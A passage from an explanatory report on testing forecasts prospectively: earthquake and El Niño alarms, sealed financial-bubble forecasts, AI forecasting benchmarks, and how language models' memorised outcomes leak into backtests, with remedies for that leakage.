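The researchers tried 16 combinations of alarm length and distance from the well. The most successful combination, 100-day alarms within a radius of 30 km, had a success rate of 73 percent. But those alarms were in force 62 percent of the time, and random alarms did as well in 8 percent of simulations. One such result in 16 attempts is not evidence of a precursor.

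Mulargia and colleagues also ran the test backwards, to see whether the radon readings followed earthquakes. For 15-day alarms, the backward link was far stronger than chance at every distance. They attribute this to earthquakes crushing rock, which releases radon. If earthquakes come in a cluster, radon released by one will appear to predict the next.

The second group used temperature, flow and other measurements from wells in Emilia-Romagna. Twenty of its 73 alarms succeeded, and random alarms did at least that well in 80 percent of simulations. The third group had trained a neural network on Italian earthquakes since 1981, and Mulargia and colleagues tested its next-day forecasts prospectively over nine months. The network predicted 73 percent of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, within the generous margin its designers allowed, but none of the 25 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more.

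### How many events does a test need?

Suppose an indicator's alarms are in force 30 percent of the time and catch three of the next four events. If the indicator is useless and the events are independent, each event has a 30 percent chance of falling within an alarm. The chance of catching at least three of the four is

*4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.0756 + 0.0081 = 0.084*

The first term covers the four ways to catch exactly three events, and the second covers catching all four. About one useless indicator in twelve would catch at least three. The probability of catching all four by luck is 0.8 percent, so an indicator needs all four to pass the usual 5 percent test.

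A good indicator often fails to achieve that. The table compares a useless indicator with one that catches three quarters of events on average. Both have alarms in force 30 percent of the time.

| Events in the test | Hits needed to pass at 5% | Chance that the useless indicator passes | Chance that the good indicator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.8% | 32% |
| 8 | 6 | 1.1% | 68% |
| 12 | 7 | 3.9% | 95% |

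If banking crises come every nine years, as in the invented example at the start, a test covering twelve crises in one country would take more than a century. Pooling several countries would be faster, but a crisis that spreads from one country to another is closer to one event than to several.

The share of time under alarm matters as much as the number of events in judging a prediction test. Alarms were in force 62 percent of the time in the radon test, so even four hits out of four would have a 15 percent probability of happening by chance.

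### Earthquake forecasts in California

Seismologists have a permanent organization for such tests, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). It grew out of a project in which a California working group began inviting researchers to submit competing models in 2001. Researchers submit the number of earthquakes they expect in each map cell and magnitude range. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the first experiment covered California for five years from 2006 and allowed only earlier data.

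Earthquake forecasters use all three kinds of test described earlier. CSEP launched a prospective experiment in Italy in August 2009. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes an initial retrospective test, in which researchers scored 12 of the submitted forecasts on past Italian earthquakes. For the pseudo-prospective test in *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), researchers recalibrated their models for each month from 2000 to 2023 using only earlier earthquakes, then simulated that month 100,000 times to produce the forecast.

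The difference between retrospective and prospective tests mattered for a set of combined models in California. The best model in the first experiment forecast larger earthquakes by smoothing a map of small ones since 1981. Rhoades and colleagues tried to improve on it by multiplying its expected rate in each cell by a factor that depended on a second model:

*combined rate = benchmark rate × exp(a + b × [log(1 + second model's rate)]ᶜ)*

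They fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to the 31 earthquakes that occurred during the experiment, from 2006 to 2010. In southern California, a second model based on how fast the crust deforms gave a gain of more than 0.5 per earthquake, which means roughly that the combined model put rates at least 65 percent higher where the earthquakes happened. Five of the combinations were significantly better than the benchmark, even after a penalty for each fitted parameter.

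In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) tested 16 of the combined models on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than the benchmark. They attribute the failure to weights that suited 2006 to 2010 but not the next decade.

Diebold preferred penalizing extra parameters to splitting the data, but here the penalty was not enough. It corrects for fitting three parameters to a sample, but only if new earthquakes follow the same pattern as the old ones. The 31 earthquakes may also have been too clustered to count as 31 independent observations.

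Eight of the 40 earthquakes had already happened when Rhoades and colleagues published the combined models in 2014, so the test was not entirely on future events. Any knowledge of those eight would have favoured the combined models, so it can't explain why they failed. A more serious limit is that seven of the 40 struck within three days in 2019, near Ridgecrest. With so few independent events, some of the combinations could still be slightly better than the benchmark.

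CSEP gets more evidence from shorter forecasts of smaller earthquakes. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (2026) evaluates 27 models that issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with their locations and 95 percent with their magnitudes. The magnitude result is probably the least impressive, because earthquake models commonly use the same standard relationship between magnitude and frequency. Bayona and colleagues left out the magnitude test for that reason. Newer models did better than older ones, which is good evidence of progress because nobody could have tuned them to the test.

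### A live alarm for El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall across much of the world. Forecasters usually struggle to predict it more than about six months ahead. *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* (Ludescher, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm meant to give warning in the calendar year before an El Niño begins.

The alarm uses daily air temperatures at 14 points in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific and 193 points elsewhere in the tropical Pacific. The program measures how strongly temperatures in the two areas move together and averages the results. This average tends to rise in the year before an El Niño. If it rises above a threshold of about 2.82 while the Pacific is not already in El Niño conditions, the program issues an alarm for the next year.

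The researchers set the threshold on data from 1950 to 1980, tested it on data from 1981 onwards and began live forecasts for 2012. Through 2025, 13 of the 14 live forecasts were right. Someone who predicted every year that no El Niño would begin would have been right 11 times, so the count of correct years exaggerates the skill. The four alarms are better evidence of skill because they covered all three El Niños that began in that period. Four alarms placed at random among the 14 years would do that only 1.1 percent of the time.

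In December 2022 the researchers tightened the rule, so that an alarm counts only if the Pacific stays below El Niño conditions for the rest of the year. Under the new rule, the record since 1981 looks even better, with nine alarms and no false ones. The change removes false alarms from 1994, 2004 and 2019, which the researchers already knew about, so only the removal of a false alarm from 2023 tested it. To their credit, they still count the 2019 false alarm in the live record.

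The network gave no alarm for 2026, which the researchers translated into a 91.4 percent probability that no El Niño would begin. Their second method, based on how disordered temperatures are within the central Pacific, pointed to a weak El Niño with a peak of about 0.84 °C above normal. In six earlier years, only the second method had predicted an El Niño, and one followed in two of those cases. The researchers combined the two signals into a 37.5 percent probability of an El Niño, using a standard formula, (2 + 1)/(6 + 2). The official American forecast in January put the probability of El Niño conditions in August to October at 61 percent.

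The World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* reports that a very strong El Niño then developed. By 12 November, the key region was 2.5 °C above normal, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026). The live record is now 13 correct forecasts out of 15, and the four alarms covered three of the four El Niños. Random alarms would do at least that well 3.3 percent of the time, which is lower than the 8.4 percent calculated earlier because the alarms covered only 27 percent of the years and each year can contain only one onset. A guesser who knew that El Niños rarely begin in consecutive years would do somewhat better than random.

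A forecast of 91.4 percent should fail about one time in twelve, so a single miss doesn't refute it. But the miss triples the probability that the alarm's record is luck, which shows that 14 years had provided little evidence.

Ludescher and colleagues also ran the network on a second temperature dataset, with a range of thresholds fitted to the full record from 1950 to 2025. The average link had just reached the lowest threshold in the range but not the highest. They noted that a liberal reading would imply an 81 percent chance of El Niño, and a strict one an 81 percent chance of none. They published both readings before the event and kept the original forecast as the official one. If they had waited until November to choose between the readings, they could have picked the one that matched the outcome.

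### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

A public forecast of a market crash might change what traders do. In November 2009, Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich launched the Financial Bubble Experiment, which kept its forecasts secret but let outsiders verify when they were made.

The group wrote its forecasts in a document and published only the document's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from the file. Changing a single comma would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint. When the group released the document six months later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text was unchanged.

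Sealing a forecast fixes its date and wording, but a dishonest forecaster could seal ten contradictory documents and open only the successful one. Announcing each document's fingerprint publicly, with a release date, prevents this because everyone knows how many documents to expect. Scoring the forecast is harder. The forecaster has to specify in the sealed document whether, for example, a bubble has ended if a share index falls by 10 percent and recovers within a month. The document also needs a baseline, since volatile markets often fall by 10 percent at some point in six months without any bubble.

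### AI systems on unresolved questions

A language model's training data may describe past events, so prediction tests are especially useful for AI forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems only on events whose outcomes nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts. Some questions, such as whether an interest rate will be higher on a given date, are generated from databases. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

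The score starts from the squared error of each probability. If a system gives an event a 70 percent chance and it happens, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. ForecastBench adjusts the average error for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to a scale on which, as the research group Epoch AI explains, 50 percent is an uninformed guess and 100 percent is perfect:

*score = 100 × (1 − √average squared error)*

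The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In April 2026, they still led AI systems on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, several AI systems had caught up overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them (p ≈ 0.15 for both).

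A high p-value alone doesn't show that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The superforecasters last answered questions in mid-2024, so their score and those of the AI systems come from different questions, and the institute admits that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though they normally work in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts.

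Good Judgment also complains that some systems copy market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Copying a current price involves no hindsight and is a sensible way to forecast. But the score then mostly measures the market's accuracy, so the market price should be one of the baselines.

A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human scores because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Together with ForecastBench, this is good evidence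 that the best AI systems now roughly match expert forecasters on questions of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reaches a similar conclusion and asks how well it will carry over to less familiar questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

Prediction tests don't remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many entrants. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list, which covers only database questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one did. A constantly updated leaderboard with many entries will often have a lucky one near the top, so a headline about the current leader needs the same allowance for chance as the best of 100 trading strategies.

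### Is it worth the wait?

Mulargia (2001), in *Retrospective selection bias (or the benefit of hindsight)*, considers two ways to avoid waiting for new events. Researchers can identify every choice they made with hindsight and correct for each, but this works only in special cases. They can also reject any past pattern that falls short of an extreme threshold, such as six standard deviations, but this would throw out some real discoveries too. Mulargia prefers to separate learning from validation when samples are small, but accepts that reaching a credible conclusion this way can take a long time.

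Testing on smaller or more frequent events shortens the wait, and the next-day forecasts in California show how much data this can produce. But success on common events may not mean success on rare ones. The Italian neural network would have looked useful to anyone who tested it only on magnitude 2 earthquakes, which rarely do any harm. ForecastBench has a milder version of this problem, because its questions range from a week to ten years ahead and the shortest-range ones resolve first.

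Long tests also put forecasters who improve their methods at a disadvantage, because each new version has to build its own record. Only the tightened version of the El Niño alarm was used for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 forecasts, two of which were right. Researchers can at least keep running the old version alongside the new one, as CSEP did with many of its models.

For rare events, a prediction test may take decades to show that a good indicator works, but it can expose a bad one much sooner, particularly if the backtest results were near-perfect. If an indicator really caught 95 percent of crises, it would have a 1 in 400 chance of missing the next two, assuming the crises are independent. The possibility of exposing a bad indicator early seems a strong reason to freeze and publish a rule, even if nobody expects to see twelve more crises.

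## How language models leak later outcomes into backtests

Live tests such as ForecastBench take weeks or years to produce scores, so researchers also backtest language models. They usually give the model only text from before the forecast date. That would remove most of the hindsight from a regression refitted at each date, but it often doesn't for a language model, whose developer may have trained it on text from long after the forecast date.

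### Outcomes stored in the weights

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next word of its training text more accurately. If many articles report that a share price soared after a piece of news, these adjustments link the news to the rise. The weights are part of the settings *θ* introduced earlier, so a model trained on text from 2023 breaks the information rule for a forecast dated 2020, whatever input it is given.

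On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its share price rose about 318 percent the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise. Asked whether the price went up or down, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest also included the headline about the loan, a correct forecast could come from interpreting the news or from recalling the outcome.

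A language model can leak later outcomes into a backtest even if its training text contains neither the question nor its answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that anything written between the forecast date and the end of training can carry information about the outcome. If the question is whether a country will enter a recession, later articles about factory closures would help the model answer it even if none of them mentioned a recession.

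In an early test for look-ahead bias in 2023, Glasserman and Lin removed company names from news headlines before a GPT model judged whether the news was good for the share price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that this improved the results, because general knowledge about the companies had hurt the model's judgments more than look-ahead had helped them. If the model had mainly been recalling returns, removing the names should have made the results worse. In 2024, Sarkar and Vafa tested models on events that nobody could have predicted at the time. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that the tests showed look-ahead bias when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from biographies.

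### Leaks through the choice of questions

Researchers can introduce further leaks when they build a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks from the choice of questions, the search engine and the assumed training cutoff.

Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions asked in 2021 and keeps only those with a known answer. One is whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known by 2025 is no. A forecaster who realizes the question comes from a backtest can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

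A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One is whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in this dataset gave away their answers this way, as did at least 10 percent in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. They recommend using a question only if the tester could verify every possible answer by the time of the evaluation. Under that rule, testers could not use the Sudan question until 2036, even though its answer is already known.

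Leaks on this scale would distort a score only slightly. If a model's squared error fell from 0.2 to zero on 3.8 percent of the questions, its average squared error across all questions would fall by less than 0.01.

Writing questions after the event causes a bigger problem. Dai and colleagues generated questions from news articles, which report far more about things that happened than about things that didn't. One question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such clues to reach over 80 percent accuracy on the dataset's yes-or-no questions. Dai and colleagues had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but this didn't remove the clues.

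### Leaks through search

Many AI forecasters search the web, and backtests try to limit them to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 resolved forecasting questions. For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

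Website owners often update a page without changing its publication date. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the date-filtered search returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose margin linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages display the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without listing a war shows that none had started by 2024.

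To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave pages from Google searches to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The searches had returned at least one page containing the answer to each question.

| Pages given to the model | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
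| Only pages with strong later evidence or the answer | 0.108 |

A forecast of 50 percent on every question would score 0.25, so search helped only when it returned later information. The same model judged which pages leaked, but its ratings mostly agreed with human reviewers' ratings. Checking the content of each page works much better than relying on its date. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37 percent of the search results that had passed a content filter, whereas the audit by El Lahib and colleagues found later information in about a third of its pages.

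A content filter cannot correct the order of search results, however. Today's search engine ranks the pages, even if they are all old. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Inexact training cutoffs

The simplest defence is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. Developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data includes nothing later. The date may cover only the main training text, and the developer may then train the model on newer user feedback.

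OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that the cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. The release date is a safer limit, because the model's weights are fixed by then and cannot reflect later events. Even after release, however, a developer can add recent facts to the standing instructions sent with each question.

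A model's measured knowledge cutoff is often earlier than its official one. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked 15 models about past economic outcomes, giving them only the date, and looked for the month after which each stopped recalling outcomes. Of the seven models with both a measurable and an official cutoff, five stopped three to eight months before the official date, one stopped at it, and one stopped a month after it. The last months before the official date may still be unsafe for backtests, because a model may have learned enough about them to improve its forecasts without being able to recall the outcomes.

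### A regression test for remembered outcomes

Gao and colleagues designed a test for look-ahead bias that doesn't require access to the training data. It checks whether a model forecasts better in cases where it seems to have memorized the outcome.

Their first version, from December 2025, used the model's word probabilities to estimate how familiar it was with its training text, according to Benhenda's *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026). This relies on a model assigning higher probabilities to the wording of text it has seen. But such familiarity scores can mislead. Arunkumar and colleagues computed them for US Federal Reserve statements and minutes, and searched for the same documents in the public training data of one model, OLMo-2. The scores mainly reflected the period and type of document. Among documents of the same type and year, they did not distinguish those found in the training data from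 those not found.

The June 2026 revision of the test uses a more direct measure, the same kind of question as in the Kodak example. The model receives a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers add up its probabilities for "up" and "down":

*recall = P(up) + P(down)*

A value near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown". They then ask the model whether a headline is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and fit this regression, which also allows for differences between companies and dates:

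*next day's return = b₁ × signal + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (signal × recall) + noise*

The interaction term, *b₃*, shows whether the signal predicts returns better when recall is high. It should be zero if the model evaluates headlines without using recalled outcomes, and a positive value suggests a leak.

In 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the interaction coefficient *b₃* was 0.162 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A one-step improvement in the signal, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.141 points higher when recall was 0 and 0.303 points higher when recall was 1. Without the recall terms, the estimated difference was 0.21 points. If the whole interaction comes from memory, about a third of the signal's apparent effect reflects hindsight. Gao and colleagues treat the test only as evidence that a leak exists, not as a measure of its size.

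Volatility may explain part of the interaction. Recall was highest in 2020, when share prices were unusually volatile, and headlines might have predicted larger moves that year even for a reader with no memory of it. A simpler regression avoids this problem by leaving out the headlines. The model's recalled direction alone predicted returns, with a t-statistic of 3.53, and only in the half of cases with higher recall. Nobody could tell from just a company's name and a date whether its shares would rise, so this is good evidence of memory.

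The same test gave a weaker result for forecasts of companies' capital spending from earnings calls, with a t-statistic of 2.01 for the interaction.

Recall fell to almost exactly zero in 2024, just after Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff of December 2023. The interaction was no longer significant, but that is little additional evidence, because a regression cannot detect the effect of recall when recall hardly varies. The signal still predicted returns in 2024, with an effect of 0.436 points per step, so the model can extract useful information from headlines about events it has never seen.

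### Trading results before and after the cutoff

Benhenda's Look-Ahead-Bench measures the practical effect on trading. AI agents divide money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla shares at the start of each month, using data up to that point. The test covers six months in 2021, which fall within the standard models' training data, and the second half of 2024, which comes after their stated cutoffs. Holding all five shares would have earned about 25 percent in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy earned above or below that.

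| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Largest model designed to know nothing after January 2020 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

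The three standard models lost most or all of their advantage, as expected if they had memorized outcomes from 2021. But random trades, which don't depend on memorization, also did 10 points worse in the second period. With five technology shares and one pair of periods, a change of 15 to 22 points is only suggestive. The models' results are also not independent, since they traded the same shares in the same months. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 to 30 shares and four periods.

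### Separating leakage from recent knowledge

A deeper problem with comparing scores before and after a cutoff is that models can score lower on later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized an answer. When they split the questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier half, the pattern researchers usually interpret as leakage.

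A model trained on data up to June will probably forecast July better than the following March, because its information about politics and markets is more recent. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage recency. They prove that a tester cannot separate it from leakage using scores alone, however many questions the test includes. If a model's average squared error before its training cutoff is 0.15, its error without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

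They also work out how leakage would affect a score if it pulls each forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Let *w* be the fraction of the distance:

*reduction in squared error = honest squared error × w(2 − w)*

Leakage reduces a forecast's squared error most when the outcome is surprising. Suppose a forecast made without leakage would give an event a 40 percent chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, reduces the error by three quarters, to 0.09. If the forecast without leakage were 90 percent, the same leak would reduce the error only from 0.01 to 0.0025.

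To estimate leakage, the tester needs a reference from outside the backtest, such as a second model that has similar recent knowledge but cannot have seen the outcomes. In an invented example, the model under test has an average error of 0.14 on questions before its cutoff and 0.19 on those after it. The second model's error rises from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. Less recent knowledge therefore accounts for 0.03 of the first model's increase of 0.05, and leakage accounts for the other 0.02. Adding 0.02 to the first model's error before the cutoff gives a leakage-adjusted error of 0.16. The tester can also look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since recent knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop abruptly.

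Zhang and Stadie checked these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text plus invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the real outcomes for one copy but not for the other. Questions with no planted documents showed no effect. One document per question reduced the squared error by about 0.01, and 64 documents reduced it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 for the hardest.

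The search for a jump in the model's error found the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on later questions. That raised its error after the cutoff and made the jump look larger.

Zhang and Stadie then compared leading models with clean models from other developers and found no significant jump for four models at their own cutoffs. But these tests could have missed leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, a range that includes the effect of 64 planted documents. The one positive result was a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, when they compared it with archived live forecasts by two related OpenAI models. But only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and the comparison with other developers' models gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant.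 The same method found clear jumps on dated programming problems with documented leaks, so it can detect large leaks.

### Asking models what they know

If models could reliably identify the facts they had learned, researchers could drop questions about those facts from a backtest. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 American financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

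Each model first had to pick the correct value from three or four options. In a separate question, it had to pair a value with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". The researchers also asked it to predict the value, with and without an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. They measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, after excluding those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27 percent.

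| Model | Correct | Answers claiming to know | Correct when claiming not to know | Predictions claiming to know, without and with a past date | Predictions correct, without and with a past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

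Telling GPT-5 that the current date was in the past almost eliminated its claims to know the answer but left its accuracy unchanged. When told that it was 31 December 2020, for example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the correct $55.51. In a backtest, that would count as a successful forecast. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that telling models to ignore later knowledge did not make them perform like models that lacked it.

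Some correct answers may come from extrapolating a trend, since GPT-5 was still right on about a third of the facts dated after its apparent knowledge cutoff. But before that cutoff, it was right on 75 percent of the facts it labeled as unknown, so dropping only the facts it labeled as known would leave most of the leak in place.

### Where the measures disagree

These tests can give different cutoffs for the same model. For Llama-3.3-70B, Gao and colleagues found that recall lasted until the stated cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for financial facts after mid-2021, although its responses still included claims of knowledge up to early 2023. The two results are compatible because the recall measure counts any definite answer of "up" or "down", whether right or wrong, so it can include confident answers about periods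 for which the model no longer has useful knowledge.

Jia found that GPT-5.5's recall of monthly economic outcomes ended in June 2025, six months before the stated cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie found that its forecasting error jumped at the stated cutoff. The results may differ because models learn some kinds of outcome later than others, or the jump may be due to chance. A tester should probably measure the cutoff with the same kind of question as the backtest uses. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this for finance with a monthly bank of questions.

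The right baseline is also uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2 percent. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. A small model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.64 overall and about 0.6 on later quarters, whose outcomes it could not have known. It may have picked up general associations with dates. Seven ordinary models scored 0.66 to 0.83, so a score of 0.66 is much weaker evidence of memory than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

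A model can also remember outcomes without using them. Jia gave models monthly economic data with and without the date. All six models from 2026 were more pessimistic about crisis months, relative to calm ones, when they saw the date. When Jia attached the date of a crisis to data from another time, their pessimism tended to follow the false date. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, could recall outcomes but showed no clear response to the date, so a recall test alone would have flagged them despite the lack of a clear effect on their forecasts.

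### Uses that seem little affected

Look-ahead bias seems smaller in some uses of language models, though the evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that the bias was modest when next-day return predictions from news were compared with those of ChronoBERT, a family of models trained only on text from before fixed dates. But Arunkumar and colleagues report that with DatedGPT, another such family, models whose training covered the outcome period were clearly better at predicting returns. For models trained on numerical series instead of text, the survey reports that including future data in training did not reliably improve forecasts.

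Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether memory helps when a language model supplies only one input to a larger forecast. Language models read Federal Reserve documents and rated, for example, how worried their writers were about inflation. A conventional statistical model then used these ratings to estimate current economic growth and inflation. Using language models that had seen later text, instead of ones that hadn't, changed the error of the growth estimates by between −3.4 and +0.9 percent, and none of the differences was significant. But the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13 percent or more, so it cannot rule out a smaller leak.

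Memory also seems to matter less for outcomes that few people wrote about. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B strongly committed to a direction for 23 percent of daily share-price moves but only 0.6 percent of quarterly changes in capital spending. Most of its capital-spending forecasts therefore probably depend little on recalled outcomes, although the significant interaction suggests that some do.

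## Methods for keeping later information out of language-model backtests

To deal with a language model's memory of outcomes, researchers can test it on events that happened after its training data ends, train a model only on text from before the outcomes, hide which company the text is about, correct the model's output, or check the reasons it gives for its forecasts. Only the first two methods keep the outcomes out of the model's weights. The other three are meant to stop remembered outcomes from affecting the forecast.

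Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B had memorized Kodak's share price rise of 29 July 2020. This could bias a test of how well the model can evaluate the previous day's headline about the government loan to Kodak to make drug ingredients.

| Remedy | What changes in the Kodak test | Is the outcome in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Score only events after the training cutoff | The researcher drops Kodak and uses headlines from after the cutoff | No |
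| Use a model trained on text up to a fixed date | A model trained on text up to 2019 reads the headline | No |
| Remove identifying details | The model reads that a company will receive a loan to make a new product | Yes |
| Correct the output | A program adjusts the answer for what the model would say from memory | Yes |
| Check each claim | A program rejects "the shares quadrupled the next day" as a reason | Yes |
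| Tell the model to ignore later events | The prompt says that today is 28 July 2020 | Yes |

### Scoring only events after the cutoff

Any model can be tested on events after its training cutoff, including models whose weights are secret. Both the forecast date and the outcome have to fall after the cutoff, because the training data can otherwise include news published between the forecast date and the cutoff.

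*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares a model's scores for finance and accounting papers with their publication outcomes, all of which came after the model's cutoff. Some outcomes could still have been in its training data, because an author's website might have listed a paper as forthcoming before the cutoff. To check, the researchers asked the model for each paper's publication status, first giving it only the title and then the title and authors. They judged its answers to be guesses.

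Because stated cutoffs are inexact, a careful tester leaves a safety margin by starting the test at the model's release date. That leaves little data. Suppose a developer releases a model in April 2026 and a researcher tests its trading until early December. Over eight months, luck gives the measured annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of 1.2, so a strategy needs a measured ratio of 2.0 to pass a test at the 5 percent level. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only a 20 percent chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about six years, and by then few people would still use the model.

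Tests with many separate outcomes, such as the next day's return for each of thousands of headlines, need less time but still cover only one stretch of market history.

Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff doesn't stop later information from leaking in through search. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' explanations into separate claims and estimated how much each claim affected the forecast. They calculated what share of that influence came from claims that nobody could have known at the forecast date. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the share was at most 0.6 percent without search. With date-filtered search, it was 16.7 to 18.5 percent, because the search returned pages with later information. A live test avoids this because no later pages exist yet.

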